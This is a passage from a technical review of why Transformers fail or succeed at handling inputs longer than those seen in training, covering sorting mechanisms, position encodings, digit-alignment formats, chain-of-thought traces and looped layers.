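|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% | 0.4% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% | 6% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% | 25% |
| 256 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

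Each model trained on about 246 million sequences, but only about two in $10^{23}$ random inputs of 16 numbers consist entirely of consecutive numbers. Training therefore hardly penalizes a model for getting such inputs wrong, even though the model has to sort inputs like these at greater lengths.

In two-stage models, the attention layer that finds the next number depends on the size of the gap to it. When the next number was only 1 higher, most of these models still found it with the second attention layer removed, so the first layer must handle these cases. At larger gaps, they needed the second layer. Forcing attention onto a wrong number confirmed this. At larger gaps, forcing it in the second layer made the model write the wrong number nearly every time. Forcing it in the first layer, along the path that bypasses the second, almost never did so by a gap of 20.

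At intermediate gaps, the two layers seem to work together. The first finds a number somewhat above the current one, and the second searches between the two. In one test, with 250 as the current number, researchers forced the first layer's attention onto higher and higher numbers. The number the second layer attended to most also rose, usually staying below the forced one, and leveled off at about 300. This narrower search may also limit dilution. At eight times the training length, the first attention layer covered 3.1 numbers on average in two-stage models and 8.7 in single-stage ones.

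### What decides between the algorithms

Small changes in the starting weights determined the outcome. Raising the scale of the second layer's random starting weights from 0.01 to 0.013 made all 100 models two-stage. Raising the first layer's scale to 0.012 instead made them all single-stage. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the layer with larger weights gets larger gradients and learns first, so a first layer that starts with larger weights can solve the task before the second becomes useful.

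Models also used the second layer more often when the task was hard for their size. With a vocabulary of 64 numbers, almost all models were single-stage, and with 512, most were two-stage. With 256, all models with 32-entry vectors were two-stage, and none with 80-entry vectors were. Making the model wider thus led it to the single-stage solution, which fails on longer inputs.

The length of the training inputs also mattered. Every two-stage model trained on at least 16 numbers sorted the longest inputs essentially perfectly, but none trained on fewer did. Single-stage models trained on 64 numbers could sort runs of 64 consecutive numbers. But models trained on longer inputs became worse at handling large gaps, because large gaps are rare in long inputs. Longer training inputs therefore change which cases are rare but don't eliminate rare cases.

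Sorting longer inputs does not require two layers, despite the advantage of two-stage models. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, all the models were single-stage, yet all of them could sort inputs longer than those in training. One-layer models with two heads could too. The failure occurred only in single-stage models with one head per layer, perhaps because one head cannot separate close numbers well enough.

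*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) also finds a one-step method in a sorting model that works on inputs longer than those in training. The paper rewrites a trained model as a program in a RASP-like language, then deletes every part that barely affects the answers. The resulting sorting program attends to numbers larger than the current one, gives more weight to smaller ones, and outputs the number with the most weight. This is broadly the single-stage method, so the same general method can extend to longer inputs in one model and fail in another, depending on how well the model separates close numbers.

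The decompiling method produced short programs for all eight algorithmic tasks on which models generalized to longer inputs, and for none of the three on which they did not. For finding the most frequent letter, the initial program was 56 lines long for a one-layer model and 16,201,616 lines long for a four-layer model, but both shrank to equivalent programs of three lines. The method also failed on five of the 14 formal languages on which models generalized to longer inputs, so failing to find a short program doesn't prove that the model has none.

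Sorting has a C-RASP program, but the single-stage models show that ordinary training on 16 numbers can still produce a solution that does not extend to longer inputs, even after hundreds of millions of examples.

### When the simpler solution extends

The two-stage solution is not always better, even though single-stage models don't use all their capacity. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same kind of model to find the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, with repeats allowed. Again some models needed the second attention layer and others did not, but this time the single-stage models did better on longer inputs.

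Two-stage models did badly when many numbers were close to the minimum, while single-stage models had more trouble with repeated numbers. Repeats cause a form of dilution, since the minimum needs a logit advantage of more than $\log n$ to outweigh $n$ copies of the second-smallest number. The extra layer in two-stage models may help with this.

As inputs get longer, more numbers fall close to the minimum, and two-stage models handle these close cases poorly. The gap between the two smallest numbers averages about 240 when there are 16 numbers, but only about 4 when there are 1,000.

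A third task was to make change by repeatedly subtracting the largest coin that fits. As in sorting, models that relied more on the second layer tended to work on longer inputs, but the split was less clear. How well a solution handles longer inputs depends on whether the inputs it gets wrong become more common with length, and neither the simpler nor the more complex solution is reliably better.

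### From small networks to large ones

Large differences between training runs also occur on other tasks. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models to add numbers of up to 35 digits. They wrote the numbers with the ones digit first and used labels to mark each digit's place. For many model sizes, accuracy on 40-digit addition fell into a high cluster and a low one. The study did not examine how the networks computed their answers, so it is unknown whether the clusters correspond to different algorithms.

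Repeating such experiments on large language models would be very expensive because each model would have to be trained many times. Zhao and colleagues instead reset part of a language model with half a billion parameters and trained it further from 80 random starts. With some mixes of training data, the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions also split into two clusters across runs. This shows that chance can matter in larger models, but it isn't evidence about how they handle longer inputs.

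The results of removing a component are also less certain in a large model. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) discusses evidence that normally inactive components can take over when researchers disable another one. A large model that answers correctly without its second attention layer may still use that layer when it is intact, so the test that separated single-stage from two-stage models could misclassify it.

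An explanation of a model that works at one input length may not hold at another. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) found that simplified versions of a model could match it on familiar inputs but not on new kinds of input. Huang and colleagues reduced this risk by checking their programs on inputs up to three times the training length. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), however, reported that a model's internal vectors on familiar inputs can help predict which rule it will follow on unfamiliar ones.

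A modest increase in model size can change the mechanism a model learns. Gatmiry and colleagues found no clean division of work by gap size in four-layer sorting models, and they leave open whether random initialization leads to different algorithms in larger models trained on ordinary text. Li, Guo and Andreas don't know whether language models use either permutation mechanism to keep track of situations described in words.

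## What changes to position encoding and input format reveal

Researchers can also look for the cause of a failure without examining the network's internals. They change one thing about the model or its input, retrain, and test whether the model now handles longer inputs. If it does, what they changed was part of the cause. Most of these experiments change how the model determines a token's position, through either the position encoding or the input format.

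### Positions outside the training range

Relative encodings seem to avoid only part of APE's problem of untrained position vectors. They depend on the distances between tokens, and short inputs contain many of the same distances as long ones, but not the longest. With a training length of 40, the largest distance is 39, while in an input of 500 tokens it is 499.

With RoPE, each pair of entries in a query or key rotates at its own speed. A pair that turns by 0.01 radians per token covers 22 degrees over 39 tokens, the longest distance in training, and 286 degrees over 499 tokens, so most of its angles in the longer input are new. ALiBi's largest penalty in the longer input is about 13 times the largest in training. The encoding in the language model T5 partly avoids new values. It adds to each logit a learned number from a table in which long distances share entries, with a single entry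 for all distances of 128 or more.

NoPE has no position values that could go out of range, but a model using it can still work out positions. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that one layer is enough to do this. If a head spreads its attention evenly and only the start token has the value 1, its output at position $t$ is $1/t$, which the feedforward block can turn into $t$. In a later layer, a query $(1, -t)$ and a key $(i, 1)$ then give the logit $i - t$, which depends only on distance. The attention patterns of trained NoPE models most resembled those of models with T5's encoding.

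### Which encoding does best

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 107 million parameters on ten tasks, including copying, addition, sorting and parity. The training length was usually 20, and the test length went up to 40. Most models were perfect or nearly perfect at the training lengths, whichever encoding they used. On longer inputs, NoPE had the best average rank, closely followed by T5's encoding. ALiBi came in the middle, and RoPE and the encoding based on sine and cosine waves did worst. An encoding can rank first on a task where all of them do badly, so a good rank does not mean high accuracy.

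They also trained three models with 1.3 billion parameters on computer code, with inputs of 1,024 tokens. The table shows each model's perplexity at the end of files of 2,750 to 3,000 tokens, given different amounts of the preceding text.

| Tokens of context | RoPE | ALiBi | NoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1,200 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 1,400 | 156 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 1,600 | 507 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
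| 2,560 | 760 | 150 | 536 |

Removing the position encoding thus delayed the failure but did not prevent it. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) reached a similar conclusion with a model trained on 2,048-token sequences.

In a preliminary test, Kazemnejad and colleagues fine-tuned the large models on their short algorithmic tasks, and the differences between encodings disappeared. They attribute this to the inputs being much shorter than 1,024 tokens. If so, the encodings had differed mainly in how they handled positions new to the model.

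Huang and colleagues found the opposite, with APE outperforming NoPE. They point out that the earlier comparison trained its models only on the first part of the position range, whereas they trained theirs on all of it. Once every position has a trained vector, APE gives the model more usable information about position than $1/t$ does. For example, it can mark every third position, which a model needs to compute three interleaved majorities. The ranking of encodings therefore depends on whether training covers the positions used in the test.

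The two studies also seem to disagree about copying, where NoPE did well for Kazemnejad and colleagues. But one version of their task repeated a single word, so the model only had to count. Another drew words from the model's whole vocabulary, so few words repeated and the model could find its place from the words themselves.

### Random positions

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, trained Transformers on the whole range of positions without using long inputs. For each batch, they drew random whole numbers between 1 and 2,048, one per token, and sorted them to use as positions. Five tokens might get positions 112, 305, 871, 1,340 and 1,902. Training therefore covers large position numbers and long distances between tokens, even though no training input has more than 40 tokens.

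They tested this on the 15 tasks that Delétang and colleagues used, at lengths 41 to 500. The table shows accuracy per output token for the best of 30 runs, which varied the random start and the learning rate.

| Task | Guessing | Waves, usual positions | Waves, random positions | Relative, usual positions | Relative, random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even pairs | 50% | 50.9% | 100% | 96.4% | 100% |
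| Sorting | 20% | 30.1% | 100% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Reversing | 50% | 50.6% | 75.6% | 58.3% | 95.1% |
| Copying | 50% | 50.7% | 72.4% | 51.7% | 75.1% |
| Binary addition | 50% | 49.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 64.5% |
| Arithmetic modulo 5 | 20% | 20.5% | 25.7% | 21.8% | 28.1% |
| Parity | 50% | 50.5% | 52.6% | 51.8% | 52.2% |

With sine and cosine position encodings, positions not seen in training were clearly the main cause of failure on even pairs and sorting, because changing only the positions raised accuracy from near chance to 100 percent. This was not the case for parity, where Ruoss and colleagues tested eleven options, including no position encoding, and accuracy never rose above 52.6 percent.

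Copying and addition improved only partly. Random positions preserve the order of tokens but not the exact distances between them. Neighboring tokens are about 50 positions apart on average in a 40-token input and about 4 apart in a 500-token input, so an attention head can't learn to attend a fixed distance back. These models also produced all their output tokens at once, so they couldn't use the symbols they had already copied to find the next one.

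This method requires choosing the highest position number in advance. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo removed this requirement in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026). They used random fractions between 0 and 1 as positions in training and spaced the test positions evenly over the same range, so the tokens of a longer input are closer together. When sine and cosine waves encoded these positions, their models copied about 80 percent of inputs correctly at twice the training length. Models with no position encoding (NoPE) copied only about 20 percent correctly at one and a half times the training length.

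The model depends on the pattern of spacing between positions it saw in training as well as on their range. With RoPE, average accuracy at copying longer inputs was 83.7 percent. It fell to zero when the training positions followed a bell curve and the test positions were still evenly spaced. When the test positions followed the same bell curve, it recovered to 81.9 percent. This dependence on spacing may be why position interpolation, which also keeps positions within the training range, did worse in the same tests without fine-tuning. Even with random fractions, accuracy still declined as inputs got longer.

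### Finding digits by their labels

The letters that Zhou and colleagues put before each digit in their sums, called index hints, turn a lookup by position into a lookup by content. Their full format also pads the numbers with zeros, and in one version the model writes the lowest digit first. With letters as labels, the input for 88 + 842 is

a0 b0 c8 d8 + a0 b8 c4 d2 =

and the correct output is d0 c3 b9 a0, which is 0930 backwards. The model takes its first label from the last digit before the equals sign, then goes back through the labels one at a time. After each label it has to write a digit.

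| Label just written | Digits with this label in the input | Carry from the previous column | Next digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 8 and 2 | none | 0 |
| c | 8 and 4 | 1, since 8 + 2 = 10 | 3 |
| b | 0 and 8 | 1, since 8 + 4 + 1 = 13 | 9 |
| a | 0 and 0 | none, since 0 + 8 + 1 = 9 | 0 |

The steps of addition are the same however long the numbers are. During training, the labels start at a random point in their sequence, so short sums also include labels used in longer ones.

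The padding gives both numbers the same length, so every column has two digits, and the extra leading zero leaves room for a final carry. With labels, addition has a RASP-L program in either digit order, but the program that writes the highest digit first is much longer because it can't get each carry from the column it has just finished.

### Digits that share a position

Index hints double the length of the input, and the model has to predict the hints as well as the digits. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha et al., 2024) instead puts the same information into the position encoding, by giving all digits in a column the same position number. For 653 + 049, the digits of each number might get positions 6, 7 and 8. The answer, 0702, is written backwards as 2070, and its digits get positions 8, 7, 6 and 5. The starting number is random in training, so every position vector gets trained.

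The models had a single layer and trained on sums of up to 30 digits. They added 200-digit numbers with a median accuracy above 95 percent over eight runs, where a sum counted as right only if every digit was right. Training on up to 10 digits was enough for 70-digit sums, and training on up to 20 was enough for 135-digit sums.

Models with ordinary APE and a random starting position also had a trained vector for every position, yet they did not generalize well to longer sums, and neither did NoPE models. For addition, then, the encoding must also show which digits belong together. Index hints provide this information too, but in Cho and colleagues' own version of that method, six-layer models reached only about 50 digits and failed completely at 70 or more. A model with index hints must first connect each label with the digit next to it, which position coupling does for it.

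The best format depended on the size of the model. One-layer models were nearly perfect on long sums only when the numbers were padded and the answer was reversed. Six-layer models did better than one-layer models when either change was missing, but slightly worse when both were present. Cho and colleagues suggest that the larger models may have learned a shortcut when the task was very easy for them.

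They also proved that one layer with two heads and vectors of 41 entries can add numbers of up to 4,094 digits if the digits share positions. In both this construction and a trained model with two heads, one head attends to the two digits in the current column. The other attends to the two digits in the previous column and the answer digit below them, which together determine the carry. Without any position encoding, a one-layer model gives the same first answer digit whatever the order of the earlier tokens, so it can get at most 0.13 percent of five-digit sums right.

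McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, developed a similar method called Abacus embeddings, which count each digit's position from the start of its number. They wrote all numbers with the lowest digit first, so digits in the same column got the same position without padding. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, their best models, which also repeated some of their layers, averaged 99.1 percent accuracy on longer sums of up to 100 digits. Standard models with Abacus embeddings averaged 92.9 percent.

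Training used a random starting position from 1 to 100, so 20-digit numbers covered positions up to about 120. That range also limits how long a number the model can handle.

### Different results from the same recipe

Even with a good format and encoding, success can depend on chance. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* compared models that used index hints and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training data. McLeish and colleagues report that some were nearly perfect at adding 100-digit numbers, while others got no 90-digit sums right. They also note that the paper reports the best of ten runs, so its high accuracies overstate how well a typical run does.

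The models with bad seeds had the same architecture and input format as the successful ones, so neither can explain why they failed. Training must have led them to a different solution, as it did in the sorting models whose starting weights determined which algorithm they learned. The results for position coupling and Abacus embeddings are stronger evidence of reliable success, because Cho and colleagues report medians and McLeish and colleagues report averages over three runs.

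### Training on the model's own answers

Self-improvement training, which Nayoung Lee and colleagues introduced in 2025, leaves the position encoding and the architecture unchanged. The model answers problems slightly longer than those it has trained on, a filter removes answers that are probably wrong, and the model trains on the rest. By repeating this process, models that started with 10-digit addition progressed to 100-digit addition.

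By the end, the model has trained on sums nearly as long as those in the test, so it has not extended the rule from 10 digits to 100 in one step. But the result shows that a standard Transformer can learn to add at that length, and that it can be right often enough just beyond its training length to produce its own training data. The method needs some correct answers to start with. If accuracy falls to chance as soon as inputs get longer, as it does for parity, the filter has few reliable answers to select. Any wrong answers that pass the filter also become training data for the next round.

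### How much of the solution comes from the designer

One objection to many of these remedies is that a person who already knows the algorithm has built part of it into the input. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that position coupling gives the model structure that is already known, and they leave finding such structure automatically to later work. They also had to design a different coupling for each task, such as a two-dimensional one for counting the mines around each square of a board.

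Aligning digits with Abacus embeddings also seems to help a model compare longer numbers but not keep track of more of them. McLeish and colleagues trained models to sort lists of up to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each, and compared Abacus embeddings with FIRE, a learned relative encoding. When the numbers grew to 30 digits, accuracy was 69 percent with Abacus embeddings and 55 percent with FIRE. When the lists grew to 30 numbers instead, accuracy was 10 percent with Abacus embeddings and 21 percent with FIRE.

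The objection is a good reason not to treat these results as evidence that Transformers learn from short examples how to add numbers of any length. It matters less if the aim is to find out why they fail. The models still had to learn to add digits and handle carries, and they could do both at many times the training length once they could find the right column. People get similar help finding the column when they write numbers under each other. More general remedies, such as random positions, build in much less information about the task, but they also improved addition far less.

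Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, argues that such remedies only patch a design that is wrong for exact rules. Wei instead proposes a network in which each position repeatedly updates its state from its near neighbors, using the same learned rule everywhere. After training on 16-digit numbers, it added million-digit numbers with 100 percent accuracy, and it also computed parity perfectly on inputs longer than those in training. But this network also has built-in structure that suits these tasks, since a rule based only on neighbors fits addition, where each carry moves to the next column, and parity, where the running answer moves along the string. The network also keeps updating until its state stops changing, so unlike a Transformer's forward pass, it can take more steps on longer inputs.

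## What written reasoning and repeated layers add

Wei's network handles longer inputs partly because it takes more steps on them. A Transformer can also take more steps, either by writing intermediate results as tokens and reading them back (chain of thought) or by running the same layers several times before it answers. In both cases the number of consecutive steps can grow with the input, so the depth limit on the S5 word problem no longer applies. However, the model still has to learn steps that work at every length.

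### How written steps remove the depth limit

Within a forward pass, information moves only upward through the layers, so the first layer can't use anything that the last one computed. Writing a token makes some of that information available to the first layer, because the next forward pass takes the token as input. To track swaps of five objects, a model can write the arrangement after every swap. Each step then needs only the latest arrangement and the next swap.

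Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a Transformer can compute anything in $T$ written steps that a circuit with $T$ gates can. The number of layers and the precision stay fixed, and the size of the vectors grows only with $\log n$, where $n$ is the input length. Roughly, the model uses earlier tokens to work out the output of one gate, then writes it as the next token. But a circuit family may use a different circuit for each input length, so this result does not provide one set of weights that works at all lengths.

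In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed how the number of intermediate steps a single Transformer writes affects which problems it can solve across all input lengths.

| Written steps for an input of length $n$ | What a Transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | At most, problems solvable with memory proportional to $\log n$ |
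| Proportional to $n$ | Every rule with finitely many states, including the S5 word problem |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

They know of no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps helps. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that, with no limit on steps, a Transformer can simulate any Turing machine, and so carry out any computation. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with a head that moves along a tape of memory cells. At each step, a fixed table of rules determines what the head writes, where it moves and which state the machine enters next.

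In Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, the Transformer simulates one Turing machine step per token. To determine what the machine's head is reading, it has to find earlier tokens written when the head was at the same cell. Adding up the head's moves gives the cell's number $x$, but attention returns averages, so at position $i$ the model gets $x/i$. The construction therefore rescales the vector $(x/i,\ 1/i,\ -x/i,\ -1/i)$ to length one, which removes $i$. For example, cell 3 gives $(3, 1, -3, -1)/\sqrt{20}$ at every position. Two of these vectors have a dot product of 1 if the cells are the same and less than 1 if they differ.

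However, the dot product for cells 100 and 101 is only about five billionths below 1. The proof assumes saturated attention, which always selects the exact match. Ordinary softmax attention would need enormous weights to tell the two cells apart. The construction proves that suitable weights exist in an idealized model, but it gives little reason to expect training to find them.

### Smaller steps and complete states

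Written steps can also make a rule easier to learn. Emmanuel Abbe, Samy Bengio and colleagues explained this in 2024 with a measure called the globality degree. It is the smallest number of tokens a learner must consider together, besides knowing how often each token occurs, to do noticeably better than guessing. Suppose the input lists a network's links in random order. The links form either one large ring or two smaller ones, and the task is to say whether two given points are connected. A few links give no information about the answer, because both kinds of network look the same until one has followed a long path.

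Abbe and colleagues argue that Transformers cannot efficiently learn such rules from final answers alone, a limit they call the globality barrier. Training on intermediate steps that each depend on few tokens overcomes this barrier, but models trained this way do not always generalize to longer inputs. In their inductive scratchpad, each new state depends only on the question and the previous state, so a late step in a long solution looks much like an early one. With this format, models solved some arithmetic tasks on inputs up to six times as long as those in training.

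A trace of this kind works only if each state contains everything the next step needs. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) tested this in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, to apply a list of operations to a string, such as reversing it or removing duplicates. The table shows how often the model got the final string right.

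| Training examples | Writes steps | 3 operations | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| One operation | no | 10.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Three operations | yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three operations | no | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

The models that wrote out their steps restated the current string and the remaining operations each time. In a related experiment, leaving this out lowered accuracy on seven operations from 85.4 to 67.6 percent.

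Liang, Yuan and Zhou proved that the error on the final answer is at most the sum of the errors at the individual steps, multiplied by a factor that does not depend on the number of steps. But longer problems seem to make individual steps less reliable, as well as adding more of them. If all the steps in a problem were equally likely to succeed, the results in the third row of the table would imply a success rate per step of 99.8 percent with three operations and 97.5 percent with nine.

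### Which traces are sure to extend

The guarantee for C-RASP, the language of counts and comparisons, also applies to written steps. If a C-RASP program can choose the next token at every point in a trace, the idealized learner will also produce correct traces for longer inputs. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, by Oliver Kraus, Yash Sarrof and colleagues (2026), proves that with a fixed vocabulary, such traces, however long, solve only problems in TC0, the class that already limits a single forward pass.

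The proof shows that a circuit can find the answer without going through the trace. The program needs nothing from the input except its counts near the end. As in the argument about copying, these counts fit into $C \log_2 n$ bits for some constant $C$, so they have at most $n^C$ different combinations. The program always continues the same way from the same combination, so a TC0 circuit can compute the counts and look up the final answer in a table with one entry for each combination.

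If TC0 and NC1 differ, no trace of this kind solves the S5 word problem at every length. As with copying, this rules out success only when there is no limit on how much longer test inputs can be than training inputs. Kraus and colleagues expect the same limitation with RoPE and ALiBi, although the learning theory does not cover those position encodings.

For problems inside TC0, the format of the trace still matters. Parity has no C-RASP program that answers directly, but it does have a trace that C-RASP can write. For the input 0 0 1 0 1 0 0, a standard trace gives the running parity after each bit, with E for even and O for odd:

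E E O O E E E

To write it, the model has to find the next bit by its position, just as it does when copying a string with repeated tokens. A shorter trace starts with E and adds a letter only when the parity changes:

E O E

Now the model only has to write the opposite of the last letter until it has written one more letter than there are 1s in the input. To do this, it counts the letters and the 1s and looks back one token. Kraus and colleagues trained models on strings of up to 30 bits. The models still worked well at 60 bits with the shorter trace, but failed with the standard one.

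### Signposts and records of change

To simulate a general computation, a model has to look up memory cells, and this raises the same two problems that make copying and last-write retrieval hard. The model has to find a cell by its address, even though many cells hold the same symbol, and then find the latest value written there, even though older values remain in the trace.

Kraus and colleagues solve the first problem with signposts, unique tokens that name the memory cells. The input 0 1 1 becomes 0 c1 1 c2 1 c3, and the trace always uses the same name for the same cell. The model can then find a cell by matching names, as it does with index hints in addition problems.

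For the second problem, the trace records each change as a pair of values. If a cell goes from 1 to 0, the model writes "1→0" as a single token, and if the value stays the same, it writes "keep". The model can then work out the current value by counting, without having to identify the latest record.

Suppose cell c3 started with a 1, and the trace so far records 1→0, 0→1 and 1→0 for that cell. The machine is in state A with its head at c3, and the trace ends with A, c3 and a separator. The next step goes as follows.

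1. From the separator, the model looks one token back to find the cell and two tokens back to find the state.
2. It counts the records for c3. Two changes led to 0 and one led away from it, so the balance for 0 is $2 - 1 = 1$. The cell started with 1, one change led to 1 and two led away, so the balance for 1 is $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$. The cell therefore holds 0.
3. It looks up the machine's rule for state A and symbol 0. Suppose the rule is to write 1, move right and enter state B.
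4. It writes the record 0→1, the new state B, the next signpost c4 and a new separator.

Each simulated step takes four tokens, so the trace grows in proportion to the machine's running time. Kraus and colleagues proved that with unlimited signposts, C\*-RASP, the extension of C-RASP to growing vocabularies, can write such a trace for any Turing machine. The idealized learner then extends it to longer inputs. The TC0 limit doesn't apply here because the program in effect keeps separate counts for every cell, and the number of cells can grow with the input. A fixed number of counts therefore no longer summarizes the input.

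No real model has an unlimited vocabulary, but a model with a context window of $N$ tokens needs only $N/2$ signposts to label an input that fills it. As with index hints, training examples can start at a random signpost so that the model learns all the signposts.

Kraus and colleagues also trained models with 25 million parameters to evaluate Boolean formulas and track swaps of five objects. The training length was 30, and tests went up to 60. Signposts clearly improved results on longer formulas. On the swaps, models with signposts generalized to 1.7 times the training length, and adding records of change helped further. With a training length of 50, only one run on swaps generalized, and it used both signposts and records of change.

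In a version of the swap task with only two kinds of object, the same objects recur often in each trace, which makes it harder to retrieve the right one when updating the state. An analysis of the first mistake in each trace showed that signposts greatly reduced errors in copying the right instruction. In longer problems, models without records of change failed mostly by updating the state incorrectly, while models with records made few such errors. Each remedy therefore seems to address the obstacle it was meant for.

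For each task and format, the results come from the best three of 21 runs, chosen partly by their accuracy on longer inputs, so they show what is possible rather than typical. The model also did not have to parse the Boolean formulas, because each operator came with the signposts of the parts it combines, and the signposts were numbered in order of evaluation.

### What gradient descent provably learns

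The signpost theorem assumes an idealized learner, but *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent can learn extendable traces for some state-tracking tasks. The inputs are chains of named variables, such as $x_1 = g_1(x_0)$ and $x_2 = g_2(x_1)$, where each $g$ is an action that changes a value. The model writes the value of each variable in turn. At each step, attention must find the latest value and the clause that contains the next action, and the feedforward block must apply that action.

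With a written trace, the length of chain a model can handle depends on the actions. In some tasks, exactly one action leads from any given value to any other, as when each action adds a number modulo 6. For these tasks, the proof shows that a model trained on chains of one and two steps generalizes to length $d^{c}$, where $d$ is the size of the vocabulary and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. If the actions are permutations and the value is the position of one object, the proof guarantees only that the model can handle chains twice as long as those in training.

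Huang, Wen and colleagues explain the difference by how strongly the model attends to the right clause. With five places, 24 of the 120 permutations move an object from place 1 to place 3. If the model attends to a wrong clause that contains one of these 24, its answer is still right, so training does less to correct its attention. Longer chains then dilute that attention. This can't fully explain their results, because a wrong clause gives the right answer almost as often with addition modulo 6 (one time in six) as with these permutations (one time in five). They also found that in the permutation task, the feedforward block learns to weight the action more heavily than the current value, which makes it harder to balance attention between the two clauses.

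In the experiments, one-layer models trained on chains of five additions were nearly perfect on chains of 160. Models trained on chains of five permutations did not generalize to nearly as long a chain. After further training on its own answers at lengths 10, 20 and 40, the permutation model matched the addition model up to length 160. Huang, Wen and colleagues also proved that repeatedly doubling the length in this way can reach the longest chain that the number of available variable names allows.

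The two theorems rest on different assumptions.

| | Signposts and records of change | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | An idealized one that fits every short trace and prefers simple models | Gradient descent that trains the feedforward block first and attention second |
| Model | Any fixed number of layers, APE | One layer, NoPE, most of the attention matrix fixed at zero |
| Task | Any computation by a Turing machine | Applying a chain of actions to one value |
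| Vocabulary | Unlimited signposts for memory cells | A growing supply of variable names, never repeated within a chain |

Both kinds of model need a vocabulary that grows, so neither conflicts with the TC0 limit for models with a fixed vocabulary. Because the steps have names, neither kind has to look up tokens by position.

### Running the same layers again

A looped Transformer adds depth without writing tokens. In one common design, the update is

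$$h^{(0)} = 0, \qquad h^{(t+1)} = B\left(h^{(t)} + e\right),$$

where $e$ contains the vectors of the input tokens, $B$ is a stack of layers and $h^{(t)}$ contains the vectors at all positions after $t$ passes. Adding $e$ on every pass keeps the input available. A three-layer stack that runs 20 times has a depth of 60 but only three layers of weights.

A written step passes on one token, while a loop updates the vectors at all positions at once. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that a looped Transformer can do anything that deterministic chain of thought can do in the same number of steps, and strictly more when that number grows only with $\log n$. For the S5 problem, a logarithmic number of passes is enough to combine the rearrangements in pairs. Li and colleagues proved that a Transformer with fixed precision stays inside AC0, which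 does not contain the S5 problem, if it writes only a logarithmic number of steps.

Ying Fan and colleagues trained looped Transformers with as many passes as the input had tokens, and the models generalized to new input lengths on iterative algorithmic tasks. But having enough passes does not ensure success, as the looped Transformer's failure on long S5 strings showed.

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, investigated what such models learn. In their main task, the model starts from an item in a network and follows a list of relations, each leading to another item. They trained three-layer models on inputs of up to 12 tokens (a starting item and at most 11 relations), with only the final answer as the training target. One model used Fan and colleagues' design. The other received the input only at the start and was trained with a random number of passes.

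In the first model, the position where the answer appears stores the current item. On each pass, that position attends to the next relation in the list, and the model applies it to the item. The researchers could read the correct item from this position on every pass, even with 15 tokens. When they replaced the position's vector with one from another input, the model applied the next relation to that input's item. This also worked at steps beyond those in training, so the model was reusing a learned step.

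The model's vectors also encode which relations it has already used. On inputs of 20 tokens, the researchers replaced the 14th relation's vector with the version from after the model had used that relation. The share of correct results at that step fell to 9.4 percent. They then added the average difference between the vectors of unused and used relations, measured only at positions 5 to 11, and the share rose to 93.8 percent. A random change of the same size had no effect.

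In the second model, the current item instead moves along the list, and each relation's position combines the item from the previous position with its own relation. The model can use an item for the next step only shortly after producing it. After further passes, the researchers could still read one item correctly 96.9 percent of the time, but the model's average score for the correct next item had dropped from 0.650 to 0.038.

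Some looped models succeeded on longer inputs without tracking every state. In another task, each step multiplies a number by a given value, adds 1 and takes the remainder modulo $M$. With $M = 50$, multiplying by 10 and adding 1 turns both 3 and 8 into 31, so mistaking 3 for 8 before this step does not change the result. Models with $M = 50$ generalized to longer inputs although most of their early states were hard to read. When $M$ is prime, multiplying by a nonzero number never merges two states. Fan and colleagues' design generalized for every composite $M$ tested, but for only one of the three primes.

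On much longer inputs, even the models that had learned a reusable step failed. On 30-token inputs, the first model got only 5.5 percent of steps 12 to 19 right. Replacing the vector that stores the current item with the one from the same pass on a matching 20-token input raised accuracy to 83.6 percent. The relations were therefore still usable, and most of the damage was in the stored item. The signal that separates unused from used relations also weakened, from about 28 at the 15th relation to 9.1 at the 23rd. In the second model, the average peak probability of the correct item fell from 0.982 at step 5 to 0.713 at step 16 on inputs with 29 relations.

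Written steps may prevent some of this gradual loss of accuracy. A token is either right or wrong, so writing it removes small inaccuracies in the vector behind it, whereas repeated layers pass the vectors on with their inaccuracies.

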